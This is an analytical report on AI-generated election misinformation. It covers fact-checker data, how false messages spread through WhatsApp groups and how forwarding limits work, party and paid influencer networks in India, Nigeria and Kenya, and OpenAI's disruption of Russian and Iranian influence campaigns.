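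Fact-checkers' figures for Brazil and India can't show which country had faster growth in AI-made fakes, because one is a count and the other a share. One organisation's count of AI-made fakes in Brazil roughly quadrupled between 2024 and 2025, while BOOM's AI share in India rose about two and a half times. The Brazilian count could have risen simply because the organisation published more fact-checks.

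### Elections after video became cheap

In autumn 2025, OpenAI released the video generator Sora 2 and Google released Veo 3.1. Chrysidis and colleagues found that the number of notes about AI-made video on X rose sharply after these releases, and Europe's fact-checkers set their records in the same months. The timing makes easily made video a likely cause, though publicity about the new tools may also have made users quicker to suspect AI.

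The content of the fakes seems to have changed as well. In India in 2024, BOOM's examples were mostly impersonations: voice clones of politicians and fake celebrity endorsements of products. The cricketer Virat Kohli was the most frequent target, with six fact-checks. In Europe in September 2026, EDMO described fake videos of recruiters dragging unnamed Ukrainians off to the front, and fabricated content showing a large crowd of Indians arriving at Zagreb airport.

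A propagandist who wanted footage of an invented event used to need real footage of something similar, and fact-checkers could often find the original. A wholly synthetic clip has no original to find. These examples show a new kind of fake but don't measure how common it is, and genuine footage with a false caption can still mislead people. False stories about protests in Albania were among the most widespread in Europe in June 2026, and they used real images and videos out of context.

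Some AI-generated content reaches audiences in both settings. AI-generated content about floods in Nepal and Tibet was among the five most widely circulated false stories in Europe in September, and the observatory thinks people probably shared the videos to make money. The people who make such videos may not care much which country their viewers live in.

Recent elections have added many cases of AI-made misinformation but little measurement of it. Bihar, a poor Indian state with more than 100 million people, voted in November 2025. The Indian fact-checkers' totals for that year cover its campaign but do not count it separately. Only 10 of the 39 AI items that Alt News checked in 2025 involved political parties, which suggests that much of India's AI-made misinformation had little to do with campaigning. Outlook India's *Manufacturing Reality* describes deepfakes circulating before the 2026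 elections in five more parts of India, including West Bengal and Tamil Nadu. This is evidence that people used the technology, but it does not show how many voters saw the deepfakes.

Counts from other campaigns, including those by the Brazilian monitoring projects, have the same limitation. Genetic Literacy Project's *AI disinformation stress test* mentions roughly 400 AI-generated images that attacked political opponents in the Netherlands. They could have dominated a small party's page and still been a tiny fraction of what Dutch voters saw.

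Fact-checkers who covered recent elections in Romania, Bulgaria, Moldova, Hungary and the Czech Republic had to deal with AI-made satire as well as deception, according to Reuters Institute's *What fact-checkers in Central and Eastern Europe learnt*. Satire also makes synthetic pictures of candidates harder to count. Monitors must either include jokes that fooled nobody or guess which pictures viewers believed, so two careful teams could report quite different numbers for the same campaign.

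The US midterms of November 2026 are too recent for much analysis. Researchers and policy experts met at Georgetown University days before the vote, and *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that election officials lacked the resources and coordination to respond to AI's risks. The Brennan Center's tests showed that popular chatbots would still produce election deepfakes that year. These findings concern the opportunity for deception and don't measure how much of it American voters encountered.

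Comparing the Brazilian campaign with the midterms or South Africa's municipal elections would require fact-checkers in each country to report items involving AI as a share of all their checks, over the same number of weeks before the vote. They would also have to treat satire the same way. Even then, the comparison would describe only the fact-checkers' caseloads, which people may shape more than the technology does.

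### Comparisons still to be made

Fact-checkers' figures are hard to compare between countries partly because each country has its own news, and some events lend themselves to AI fakes more than others. One solution is to compare fact-checks about the same event. *Ballistic Fakes*, published by the Israel Internet Association (ISOC-IL), analysed 592 fact-checks of false content about the Israel–Iran war, by 50 organisations in 15 languages. With a collection like this, researchers could compare, for example, the shares of Hindi and German fact-checks that involve AI-generated content. Fact-checkers would still differ in which claims they choose to check, but researchers could reduce this effect by looking only at falsehoods that circulated in both languages.

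Fact-checks alone cannot separate the effect of the app from that of the country. None of the studies described so far used the same method to study private chats and public feeds in one country, and none measured the AI-generated share in Western private chats.

Researchers could ask people in Lucknow and Leipzig to donate the messages from their WhatsApp groups and a record of what appeared in their social media feeds during the same month, then run the same detector and recall check on all four collections. The platform would be the more likely explanation if the AI share were higher in the feeds in both cities, and the country would be if the share were higher in Lucknow on both kinds of platform. The donations would also show how many participants had received any AI-made falsehoods. This design would work poorly for text until there is a reliable way to recognise short messages written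 by a language model.

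## How does a false message travel through chat groups?

A false message on WhatsApp reaches a large audience when people who belong to more than one group forward it between them. Researchers estimate that in rural Uttar Pradesh, viral misinformation, hate speech and propaganda reached nearly twice as many people as other viral messages. They did not separate AI-made items from the rest, so their results describe the routes a deepfake could take but not how far deepfakes travel. WhatsApp's limits on forwarding are easy to get around, but they seem to have slowed viral messages.

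### From one group to the next

Suppose someone posts a fake video of a local politician to a cricket club's chat group. Every member receives it. Most ignore it, but one forwards it to a family group and a neighbourhood group, whose members can forward it again. Anyone else who belongs to both the cricket club's group and the neighbourhood group now has two copies from different people, and the second may look like confirmation of the first.

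Public political groups are closely connected through shared members. In *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019) studied such groups around elections in Brazil, India and Indonesia, and linked any two groups that had a member in common. In India, 93% of the 5,839 groups formed a single network, and the average route from one group to another crossed only about three links. The connected share was lower in Brazil (65% of 414 groups) and Indonesia (55% of 217), perhaps because the researchers had found fewer groups there. Some Indian users belonged to more than 300 groups. Family groups are probably less well connected, because each person belongs to only a few.

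Even in these networks, nearly 80% of images appeared only once, and most of those that reached a second group disappeared within two days. A few were still appearing in Brazil and India two months later.

On a feed, by contrast, ranking software can show a post to strangers, and one repost by a popular account shows it to many followers at once. Meta's *How WhatsApp Is Fighting Misinformation in Brazil* emphasized this difference in 2018, arguing that anyone who wanted to reach a million people on WhatsApp would have to create more than 4,000 groups. With groups of 256 members, the maximum at the time, the number is closer to 3,900. Some groups now have over 1,000 members, and at that size about 1,000 groups would be enough. More importantly, nobody has to create the groups, because a message that people want to forward will spread through existing ones.

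### Tracing messages in Uttar Pradesh

In *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp*, Yuxin Liu, Amin Rahimian and Kiran Garimella tried to reconstruct the routes that messages take between groups. About 3,500 people in Uttar Pradesh donated 5.1 million messages from 5,953 groups between October 2023 and June 2024. The researchers could see when a video appeared in each group, but not where the person who posted it had found it. They estimated that their data covered only about 2% of the groups a message might pass through.

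The researchers first matched copies of the same item, including cropped or slightly altered ones. They then used the timing to infer the most likely route. If a video appeared in one group at noon and in a second at five past, the first group is a likelier source for the second than a group that had the video a week earlier. Finally, they estimated how many groups the item had reached in total from the few they could observe.

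The breadth of such a tree is the average number of new groups that receive the message from each group, and its depth is the number of rounds of forwarding. With a breadth of 2 and a depth of 2, the message goes from one group to two more and then to another four, making seven groups in all. For breadth *b* and depth *h*, the total is (*b*^(*h*+1) − 1) ÷ (*b* − 1).

A professional fact-checker sorted 2,019 items from late 2023 that WhatsApp had labelled "forwarded many times". The table shows the average breadth and depth the researchers found for each type, and a rough number of groups calculated from the formula.

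| Type of message | Breadth | Depth | Groups reached (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 3.82 | 4.92 | 990 |
| Hate speech | 3.78 | 4.89 | 910 |
| Misinformation | 3.68 | 4.86 | 770 |
| Other viral messages | 3.47 | 4.77 | 530 |
| Unsorted messages, mostly not viral | 2.85 | 4.50 | 170 |

Small differences in breadth compound with each round. Misinformation's breadth was only 6% greater than that of other viral messages, but after nearly five rounds misinformation had reached about 45% more groups. Accounting for group size, Liu and colleagues estimate that the three harmful types together reached about five times as many people as normal messages and nearly twice as many as other viral messages. The comparison with other viral messages is fairer because every harmful item in the sample had gone viral, whereas few normal messages do. The fivefold gap therefore partly reflects how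 the researchers chose the items.

The totals are much less certain than the ranking. When the researchers tested their method on simulated messages whose routes they knew, it overestimated the depth of the shallower trees by 17% to 25% and underestimated their breadth by 9% to 13%. Correcting for errors of that size would cut the total of 770 groups for misinformation by more than half. Similar errors would affect every type of message, so they should change the ranking less. The ranking also stayed the same when the researchers assumed that they had seen anywhere from 1% to 5% of the groups.

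Video was the most common format for all three harmful types and accounted for about 87% of the hate speech and propaganda. But format explains little of the difference in spread. After adjusting for format and number of forwards, the researchers found that misinformation added 0.33 to a message's breadth, while video added only 0.04.

Only about 7% of the viral misinformation was text, although text made up half of all the donated messages. False text may be less popular, but people can also paste text into a new message, which has no forwarding history and so never gets the "forwarded many times" label. A rumour could pass through hundreds of groups this way without entering the sample.

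In the same study, messages spread about equally widely whether the first person to post them had finished high school (a breadth of 2.79) or not (2.77), and age and income made no clear difference. However, the researchers saw so few of the groups that the first poster they could identify was rarely the person who had started the chain. The result is therefore only weak evidence on whether rumours started by less educated people spread more widely.

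Liu and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, which found that false news also spread faster, deeper and more broadly than true news on Twitter. That study tracked cascades between individual accounts, while the Uttar Pradesh cascades ran between groups, so the results cannot be compared to determine where falsehoods have the bigger advantage. They do suggest that neither ranking software nor a private chat is necessary for a falsehood to spread further than other messages.

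Exposure to misinformation may be more concentrated on social media feeds than in chat groups. Liu and colleagues also cite research by Grinberg and others on the 2016 US election, which found that 1% of Twitter users encountered 80% of the misinformation. No equivalent figure exists for people in the Uttar Pradesh groups. The sorted misinformation came from only 122 groups, but that sample covers three months and includes only items that had gone viral.

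### Viral messages in three countries

Viral falsehoods are common in some very different kinds of chat. For *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp*, Garimella, Cintaqia and colleagues (2025) collected 1,391 messages labelled "forwarded many times" from private groups. The people who donated them were 31 Hindu men from a village in Jharkhand, India, 74 university students in Indonesia and 75 people in Colombia, many of them well educated.

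Misinformation made up 26% of the viral messages in India, 30.5% in Indonesia and 10.5% in Colombia. These shares are much higher than misinformation's share of everything the donors received. They are not a sound basis for ranking the countries, because a village in Colombia might have looked more like the one in Jharkhand than like the Colombian sample.

The topics of false messages differed more between places than the routes they took. In the Indian village, 44% of the viral misinformation was anti-Muslim. Indonesian students received false health advice and a story about a student who died after eating chocolate straight after instant noodles. In Colombia, 45% of the misinformation was political, and much of the rest was frightening alerts, including a rumour, circulating in Latin America since 2016, that escaped convicts were abducting children.

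Fact-checkers had already debunked 97 of the 275 false items, or 35%. These recycled rumours fit the sceptics' view that AI adds little, but the study did not record how many of the items were AI-made.

Garimella and colleagues found hardly any objections to the falsehoods, with at most one correction in India, one in Indonesia and none in Colombia. The Indonesian students could presumably read a fact-check without difficulty, so low literacy can't fully explain the lack of corrections. But the people who sorted the messages saw only the ten before and the ten after each viral item, so they would have missed any correction sent privately or, in a busy group, posted later that day.

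### Deepfakes in South Africa's 2024 election

The most detailed account of AI-made falsehoods moving through chat groups comes from South Africa. For *AI-Driven Disinformation and Political Influence on WhatsApp in South Africa’s 2024 Elections*, Gregory Gondwe and 15 research assistants followed 47 politically active groups from late February to the end of June 2024. They found some groups through public invitation links and others through the assistants' contacts, and asked administrators for permission to enter the closed ones. The groups had between 24 and just over 1,000 members, and the researchers collected 22,384 messages from 6,283 people.

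Three deepfakes stood out. One showed Joe Biden, then US president, threatening sanctions if the governing African National Congress (ANC) won. Another showed Donald Trump endorsing uMkhonto weSizwe (MK), a new party. The third showed the rapper Eminem backing the Economic Freedom Fighters (EFF), a left-wing opposition party, and attacking the ANC. Each clip reached an audience that liked its message. Anti-ANC groups saw the Biden video as confirming their existing view of the party, and MK supporters celebrated Trump's endorsement as a diplomatic breakthrough.

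Gondwe traced part of the Trump video's route, from one group of more than 500 members to five others. Three people who belonged to more than one of the groups passed it on. As in the cricket club example, no central account broadcast it to everyone. Gondwe warns that this route is only a fragment and may not be typical.

Messages moved fastest in groups of more than 300 members, and content often began to spread when an administrator or a very active member posted it. Gondwe attributes this to members' trust in these people, but he acknowledges in a note that his data cannot measure trust. Content from administrators may also spread because they post at busier times or choose material they know the group will like.

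Unlike in the three-country study, some members posted corrections, perhaps because these groups existed to argue about politics. Other members dismissed the corrections as propaganda or foreign meddling, or answered with sarcasm, emojis and mocking memes. The deepfakes kept circulating after fact-checks appeared in the groups. But Gondwe could not always tell which came first, so he treats this as evidence that the videos persisted, not as proof that the fact-checks failed.

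Gondwe's team also sorted the false and misleading messages by their appeal. Fear accounted for 41%, and race, religion or other group identity for 32%. The remaining 27% imitated the look of professional journalism. These percentages cover all the disinformation the team identified, whether or not AI produced it. One widely shared post warned that a particular result would "trigger international sanctions overnight", much the same claim as in the Biden video. Someone could have written that post without AI, and the study doesn't estimate how much of the text came from a language model.

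The article's audience figures are upper limits on potential reach. It reports more than 158,000 "recorded views" for the Trump video and over 173,000 viewers for the Eminem video, but WhatsApp provides no view counts for group messages. According to the notes, the Trump figure adds the membership of the groups to views on outside platforms such as TikTok or YouTube, with some double counting. The notes describe the Eminem figure as the combined membership of several large EFF groups. That is hard to reconcile with the sample, because even 47 groups of 1,000 members each would have only 47,000 members in total, so the Eminem figure may be too high even as an upper limit.

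Gondwe describes the groups as saturated with AI-generated content, but he doesn't report what share of their content was AI-generated overall, so his account doesn't contradict the low figure for images in Uttar Pradesh. He also chose politically active groups, where deepfakes of politicians are most likely to appear. He did not study other platforms, and supporters of the same parties might have welcomed the videos just as warmly on Facebook. The study provides good evidence that deepfakes can spread through chat groups during an election, but little evidence of how many voters they reached.

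### How the forwarding limits work

WhatsApp cannot remove a false message that it cannot read, but it can slow forwarding. Until 2018, users could forward a message to everyone in their address book. The company first tested a limit of 20 chats at a time. WhatsApp's *More changes to forwarding* (2018) announced a trial limit of five in India, where people forwarded more than anywhere else, and the company extended that limit worldwide in January 2019. In April 2020, WhatsApp limited the forwarding of messages labelled "forwarded many times" to one chat at a time.

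WhatsApp can track how often a message has been forwarded, even though messages are encrypted, because each one carries a counter. According to WABetaInfo, a site that follows changes to the app, WhatsApp treats a message as frequently forwarded once the count reaches five. The counter does not record who forwarded the message.

A simple example shows why the limit matters. Imagine that every group has 100 members, that 1% of them forward a certain message, and that no two groups overlap. The number of new groups that receive the message from each existing group is the number of members, times the share who forward it, times the number of chats each forwarder chooses:

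- with a limit of five chats: 100 × 0.01 × 5 = 5 new groups
- with a limit of one chat: 100 × 0.01 × 1 = 1 new group

If each group passes the message to an average of five new groups, it spreads from one group to 5, then 25, then 125. If the average is one, the message keeps spreading at a steady rate. If only 0.5% of members forwarded it under the one-chat limit, the average would fall to half a new group and the message would soon die out. But the limit applies to each forwarding action, not to each person, so a sender can still reach five groups by forwarding the message five times. MacRumors (2020) noted when the limit was introduced that mass forwarding was still possible but took much more manual effort.

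The one-chat limit also takes effect late. If it applies only after five rounds of forwarding, and each round reaches five times as many new groups as the last, the message has already reached 3,906 groups (1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125). In 2022, WABetaInfo reported that WhatsApp was introducing a rule that let users send an already forwarded message to only one group at a time. Under that rule, the message in the example would reach five new groups each round, for a total of 26 after five rounds, including the original group. Users could still forward the message again to other groups, or send it to individual contacts as well.

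### What the limits achieved

WhatsApp says its earlier limits reduced forwarding worldwide by 25%. About two weeks after the one-chat limit took effect, the company reported a 70% fall in highly forwarded messages, according to The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits* (2020). Such a large and sudden fall suggests that the limit changed behaviour.

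Still, neither figure separates false messages from jokes and prayers, so the forwarding of false messages may have fallen by more or less. WhatsApp imposed the limit after a surge in forwarding early in the pandemic, so some of the 70% fall may have come from the surge subsiding. If people responded to the limit by saving a video and posting it as a new message, the count of highly forwarded messages would also have fallen, even though just as many people saw the video.

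Independent researchers have had to rely on simulations and public groups. Melo and colleagues simulated a viral message spreading through the networks they had mapped, and varied how many groups each person could send it to. Compared with the original limit of 256, a limit of five delayed the spread by a factor of up to a hundred, but it did not stop a highly viral message from reaching the whole network.

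That last result is partly due to the simulation's design. In the basic version, people never lose interest, so the message eventually reaches everyone connected to it and a limit can only delay it. In another version, interest expires, but a message could still reach more than half of the users under the five-chat limit if it stayed interesting for long enough. Most real images disappear within two days, so a delay can keep many people from ever seeing one. The simulation predates the one-chat limit, which should cause longer delays.

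*Don't Break the Chain* (Melo, Hoseini and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 10 million messages from 1,101 public political groups in Brazil and found that users could easily bypass WhatsApp's forwarding restrictions. Among duplicates of content that WhatsApp had labelled "forwarded many times", 59% lacked the label and would also have escaped the one-chat limit. The studies in Uttar Pradesh and the three countries used the label to identify viral content, so they would have missed any unlabelled copies.

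Public political groups probably contain more people determined to spread a message than family groups do. Someone who forwards a clip out of habit may well stop after one chat, but a party worker with a list of groups has a reason to continue. The limits are therefore likely to restrain casual forwarding more than organised distribution. AI could widen that difference, because an organiser could generate a slightly different clip for each group, and each version would start with its forwarding count at zero. None of these studies looked for that tactic.

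## Who produces the misinformation, and what does AI change for them?

Political parties, paid influencers and foreign propagandists were spreading misinformation long before generative models were available, and they already had the volunteers, chat groups and followers to reach an audience. AI lets them make videos more cheaply, translate faster and reword messages as often as they like, but it can't give a newcomer a network of neighbours who pass messages on. AI is therefore likely to help organised groups more than lone forgers.

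### From party headquarters to a village group

In 2018, India's ruling BJP decided to connect its national leaders by WhatsApp with local party workers, according to Udayavani's *BJP To Form WhatsApp Groups Linking Members With National Leadership* (2018). These workers each keep in touch with the voters on one page of the electoral roll. Rest of World, a news site that covers technology outside the West, spent five months before the 2024 election observing the party's network in Mandi, a Himalayan town of about 26,000 people. A BJP worker there said he had 500 volunteers overseeing about 400 groups, which is about one volunteer for every 52 residents. Some groups served a single polling booth, and others were for farmers, doctors, women or members of a particular caste.

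The BJP's material for the day comes from New Delhi each morning. The party's head of social media in the Indian state of Himachal Pradesh studies it and holds a half-hour meeting with workers from across the state. Volunteers then post the material in groups for the district, the sub-district and finally the polling booth. In Rajasthan, another state, one smartphone could send a post to every BJP group in a district within an hour, according to a party worker quoted in Newslaundry's *Lord Ram, Congress-bashing, Kanhaiya Lal* (2023).

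The last step depends on personal contact. A former BJP consultant told Rest of World that a booth covers only 700 or 800 people. One volunteer quoted by the Deccan Herald had to meet 60 assigned voters face to face, encourage them to vote for the BJP and add their phone numbers to the party's groups. These voters then receive messages from Delhi through a group that someone they have met added them to.

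Most of what Rest of World saw was praise for Prime Minister Narendra Modi, the party and Hinduism. A local BJP leader said volunteers put material unsuitable for official groups, including misinformation and hate speech, in "third-party" groups, which look independent but are run by party volunteers. He showed reporters an email containing such material, which he said came from a national coordinator. In one of these groups, an anonymous account posted a photograph of Arvind Kejriwal, an opposition leader, wearing a skull cap at a Muslim celebration in 2016. The caption called him a CIA asset and a terrorist. The person behind the account admitted to reporters that most of what it shared was untrue.

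The network also speeds the spread of falsehoods the party did not make. In January 2024, an electrician in Mandi found a Facebook video of police dragging young men away, with captions claiming the men had attacked a Hindu procession in Mumbai. The footage came from a 2022 protest in Hyderabad. He posted it in a group for finding odd jobs that belonged to the BJP-run network, and within ten minutes it had reached groups with more than 1,700 residents. He said he hadn't realised the video was old.

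Volunteers receive no cash, but the local leader said the party rewards some of them with jobs and contracts. It cannot reward everyone, and he estimated that 30% to 40% of booth-level volunteers leave and have to be replaced. A better video generator would not reduce the ongoing work of keeping the network staffed.

The size of the BJP's operation is hard to verify. The Deccan Herald reports more than five million groups, but that figure comes from party leaders, who may want the operation to look formidable. The opposition Congress party told Rest of World that it leaves much more to its state teams. The Mandi example shows what an unusually well-organised party can do, and other parties may have nothing comparable.

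### Paid networks in Nigeria and Kenya

Nigerian parties built a similar chain for the 2023 presidential election. Samuel Olaniran, in a chapter of Udupa and Wasserman's collection, describes private campaign groups whose administrators gave him access. An approval group of at most seven people vetted each message. A media team then sent it to a general group of 20, and coordinators passed it down to groups for states, local government areas and wards.

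Automation played a larger part in the previous election, in 2019. One administrator told Olaniran that his side had used third-party software and the electoral register to message up to 10,000 voters every half-hour. Changes to WhatsApp made this impossible by 2023, so the campaign relied more on people, including consultants who wrote messages in local languages. Supporters also played voice notes in those languages to voters who were offline, read little or had poor eyesight.

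Whistle-blowers from two Nigerian political parties told the BBC for *Nigeria elections 2023* that parties secretly paid influencers to spread disinformation about opponents. One strategist mentioned a payment of up to 20 million naira, about $45,000 at the time. Other influencers received gifts, government contracts or political appointments.

In Kenya, Odanga Madung and Brian Obilo of the Mozilla Foundation reported in 2021 that organisers used private WhatsApp groups to tell paid influencers which hashtags to promote publicly on Twitter. The organisers of the Nigerian campaign also used WhatsApp to send supporters links and lists of Twitter accounts to target. A study of either platform alone would miss part of such an operation.

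### What campaigners in India and Taiwan did with AI

*Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of how such people use AI. It draws on 64 hours of interviews with 72 people, 35 in Taiwan and 37 in India, around the two places' 2024 elections. The interviewees in Taiwan were people who defend against propaganda, such as fact-checkers, journalists and officials. Those in India also included people who create political content, such as consultants, influencers and advertisers.

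The researchers sorted AI portrayals of politicians by whether the use of AI was obvious or hidden and whether the portrayal was flattering or derogatory.

| Category | Use of AI | Portrayal | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft fake | Obvious | Flattering | Modi's likeness on a dancing rapper |
| Auth fake | Hidden | Flattering | A candidate's speech, dubbed into other languages with permission |
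| Deep roast | Obvious | Derogatory | Two opposition leaders' faces in a Bollywood scene about failure |
| Deepfake | Hidden | Derogatory | A speech altered to include controversial statements |

Some other researchers would call all four categories deepfakes, which is one reason counts of deepfakes differ so much. Only the last category fits what most of the fact-checkers and journalists had expected, and they had seen relatively little of it.

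Daepp and colleagues also found three uses of AI that did not depend on portraying a candidate. In "AIPasta", a language model rewrites the same message many times so that a coordinated campaign looks like many people speaking for themselves. An Indian influencer said that ChatGPT's captions varied more than a hired writer's, so people watching for spam on Twitter were less likely to notice a paid campaign. "Precision propaganda" adapts content to a narrow audience, such as videos that Indian campaigners made to suit viewers' caste and occupation. "AI slop" is low-quality or absurd material, such as videos that replaced farmers with robots.

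The Indian creators could often achieve what they wanted without deceiving anyone. Ritwick Shrivastav, a political consultant, said his team had made one AI image of a candidate cartoonish so that viewers would know it wasn't real. He thought people who agreed with its message would not care.

Some producers also disclosed their use of AI because they feared legal consequences. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who runs an AI company, temporarily stopped making synthetic videos after a deepfake of the Indian actress Rashmika Mandanna caused a national outcry. He and other technologists later published a pledge to be transparent about AI, and he began putting a visible watermark on his work. In Taiwan, distributing deepfakes of candidates could lead to prison.

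Publicly known creators also had businesses to protect. The founder of a social media marketing firm said that clients would stop hiring him if they learned he had done something underhand. To be believed, a fake also has to fit what people already know. Eve Chiu, head of the Taiwan FactCheck Center, doubted a video of an American politician backing a Taiwanese party because a genuine endorsement would have caused an international outcry.

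These explanations are believable, but the study probably understates how common deception was. The researchers found interviewees through experts and referrals, and a consultant who secretly makes illegal fakes has good reason to decline an interview or describe only the harmless work. The researchers also did not count what circulated. Their finding that deceptive deepfakes were uncommon fits the low share of political AI images in Uttar Pradesh's chats, but the interviews alone could not establish it.

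Fear of the law and of lost business also does little to restrain people whom nobody can identify. Daepp and colleagues note that troll groups and content farms can discard an account and start again, and that foreign operators may be beyond the reach of local courts. The anonymous account in Mandi had no professional reputation to lose. These fears may therefore deter deception least among private third-party groups.

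### What AI makes cheaper

AI most clearly helps producers by making video easier to create. One Indian consultant showed Daepp and colleagues how a prompt could make a video of a message he would once have sent as text or a still picture. Video spreads much further than images in chats, and it can reach people who cannot read.

AI has also made translation cheaper. Shrivastav, who is from northern India, hired local staff in other parts of the country, who used ChatGPT to translate their messages to him into English. The English was poor, but it was good enough for him to work anywhere in India. Models still performed worse in languages with little written training material, so the saving was probably smallest in the languages of some communities that fact-checkers also serve worst.

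Voice cloning was already cheap. Indian fact-checkers told Daepp and colleagues that people used the voice-cloning service ElevenLabs much less for fakes after it introduced a fee of only $1 a month. The researchers attribute the drop to the payment details, which tied each user to a real identity. If they are right, the risk of being traced deterred creators more than the price did.

Personalised messages are now easy to write, but it is less clear that they work better. Simon and Altay, in *Generative AI and elections*, cite experiments in which GPT-4's tailored messages were not significantly more persuasive than its untailored ones. They also point out that a campaign needs accurate data about voters and a way to reach them. The BJP has an advantage in both, because its volunteers already sort people into groups by place, profession and caste.

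AI cannot supply the local knowledge that makes a rumour plausible. The BJP's social media head in Himachal Pradesh told Rest of World that he relied on workers around the state to tell him what was happening, and volunteers in Mandi searched for damaging information about local opponents. Somebody has to find that information before a language model could turn it into ten different messages.

More content is not always useful, either. The BJP leader in Mandi received so much third-party material by email that he grew tired of deleting it. His groups already had enough generic attacks on national politicians, but they might have had a use for a convincing video about a village road or a district candidate, which headquarters would rarely have time to make.

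Almost nothing is known about how much campaigns have used language models to write false text for private chats. The examples of AI-written text from India are Twitter captions and messages between colleagues, but a political party could easily paste similar text into WhatsApp.

### Why an old photograph can be the better purchase

Cheaper production may change little if most of the money goes to distribution. Suppose a consultant pays $100 to have a smear video made and $900 to distribute it through influencers and group administrators. If AI cuts the production cost to $1, the total falls from $1,000 to $901, or about 10%.

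The consultant could spend the same $901 on an old photograph with a false caption. Suppose either item reaches 10,000 people, the photograph misleads 2% of them and the AI-made clip 3%, and the consultant values each misled voter at $10. If someone traces the item back to the consultant, the consultant will lose $50,000 in legal costs and future business. The chance of this is lower for the photograph (1%) than for the clip (4%), because the consultant can pass off a wrong caption as an honest mistake.

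| | Old photograph | AI-made clip |
|---|---|---|
| People misled | 200 | 300 |
| Value to the consultant | $2,000 | $3,000 |
| Production and distribution | $901 | $901 |
| Expected cost of exposure | $500 | $2,000 |
| Net gain | $599 | $99 |
| Net gain with nothing to lose from exposure | $1,099 | $2,099 |

The consultant does better with the photograph, even though the clip is more convincing and costs no more to make. An anonymous operator with nothing to lose does better with the clip. This result depends on the invented numbers. If the clip were only one percentage point more likely than the photograph to expose the consultant, the consultant would choose the clip too.

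A partial check may also make a cheapfake that uses a real photograph more believable. Anyone who looks up the photograph of Kejriwal, for example, will find that he did attend the Muslim celebration. The excuse of an honest mistake can also be plausible, since the electrician in Mandi seems to have made one.

Cheapfakes would lose some of their appeal if the public stopped being shocked by AI-made content, or if police and clients stopped caring who made it. Campaigns would also have more reason to use AI when they have no suitable old footage, for example of a little-known local candidate.

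### Russian and Iranian campaigns on open platforms

Unlike the BJP's volunteers, foreign propagandists who target public platforms and news sites have to win the trust of strangers. In October 2026, OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts behind two such campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian.

The Russian operators set up a fake research organisation in Latin America, according to Antoniuk (2026) in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The local researchers they hired wrote much of the published material and apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to help them write scripts for audio recordings and forge documents that looked like leaks. Some of their false stories spread widely enough that fact-checkers examined them and officials denied them.

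Producing fakes was only a small part of the Russian operators' work. They mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). In the operation that OpenAI considered the widest-reaching it had found, the operators said they had impersonated a Peruvian education authority and persuaded schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whom many Poles revile. A Peruvian outlet reported one event, and a Polish outlet then covered it. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting a ban on entry for Bandera's supporters. The operation relied more on schools, journalists and an old grievance than on synthetic media. OpenAI found that the operators also took credit for events they had not caused, so their reports are a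 poor guide to their influence.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish articles and write pitches to editors. Antoniuk reports that about a dozen outlets, one with almost two million Facebook followers, ran nearly 100 of the articles. The operators also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which got few likes or replies. OpenAI found more generally that stories placed in news outlets reached more people than fake accounts did.

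Another Russian campaign sought credibility more directly, by using the names of real experts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) reported that the company had banned accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, which described itself as an expert community in Israel. According to *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, by the Council on Foreign Relations, the institute's website listed at least three experts from the American think tank, none of whom had heard of the institute.

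Unlike the party networks in India and Nigeria, these campaigns had no neighbours or relatives to vouch for their messages, so they used editors, experts and schools. The largest Russian campaign targeted Latin America, so the difference is not simply between Western and non-Western countries. OpenAI's cases are an incomplete sample, because the company can investigate people who use its own services but not those who run an open model on their own computers.

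### Should people worry more about humans than about AI?

In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) make the best-known argument that AI has received too much of the blame. After reviewing the 2024 elections, they concluded that politicians' willingness to lie and break other norms mattered much more than AI. They consider voter disenfranchisement, intimidation of election officials and attacks on journalists more pressing threats to democracy.

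Simon and Altay argue that people consume and share misinformation that suits their views, and that those most receptive to it often search for it. The internet already contains more misinformation than anyone could read, so more supply need not lead to more consumption. They also don't expect better quality to make much difference, because a crude fake is good enough for people who want to believe it. They argue that the source matters more. A shaky phone video from the BBC will have more impact than a perfect one from an ordinary user, and AI can hardly make a source more trustworthy.

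Much of the evidence from party networks supports them. The falsehoods in Mandi's groups included old footage and photographs, and the volunteers gave the party its reach. According to LAist, Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, similarly said in 2024 that AI could produce more propaganda and translate it better but did not solve the problem of distribution.

Evidence from 2024 may not hold for much longer. Simon and Altay published their paper in July 2025. New video generators followed, and counts of AI-made fakes in Europe then reached a record that autumn. Better tools alone would not refute their argument about demand, which applies to fakes of any quality. The argument would be weaker for claims that people had no prior wish to believe, such as a fake announcement that a polling station has moved.

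Daepp and colleagues instead think that legal and reputational risks restrained deceptive deepfakes. They found that skilled creators got round the safeguards on commercial models by running open ones, and that well-funded campaigns got round limits on distribution by paying influencers and content farms or by messaging voters directly. They also think AI was already helping the same creators and campaigns work in more languages and avoid detection. If so, counting deepfakes is a poor way to measure AI's influence, because much of its contribution would be text that looks like ordinary writing.

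The Iranian campaign also shows that content can affect distribution. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI helped the operators write text authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which would have been much harder a few years earlier. This gave the operators access to readers who already trusted those outlets. Some of the access required little persuasion, however, because one invented journalist posted in a section of the American site Daily Kos that anyone can join and that staff do not review beforehand.

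Simon and Altay's reassurance is weakest where trusted sources spread the misinformation themselves. They argue that AI-made falsehoods from untrusted sources will have little influence as long as mainstream media and trusted influencers don't misuse the technology, and they cite the restraint of news organisations in Western democracies. A voter in Mandi may trust the volunteer who runs the neighbourhood group at least as much as a newspaper. If that volunteer forwards an AI-made clip, the volunteer gives it a credibility that AI could not. Simon and Altay limit their paper to broadly democratic systems and call for more research in other political and cultural settings.

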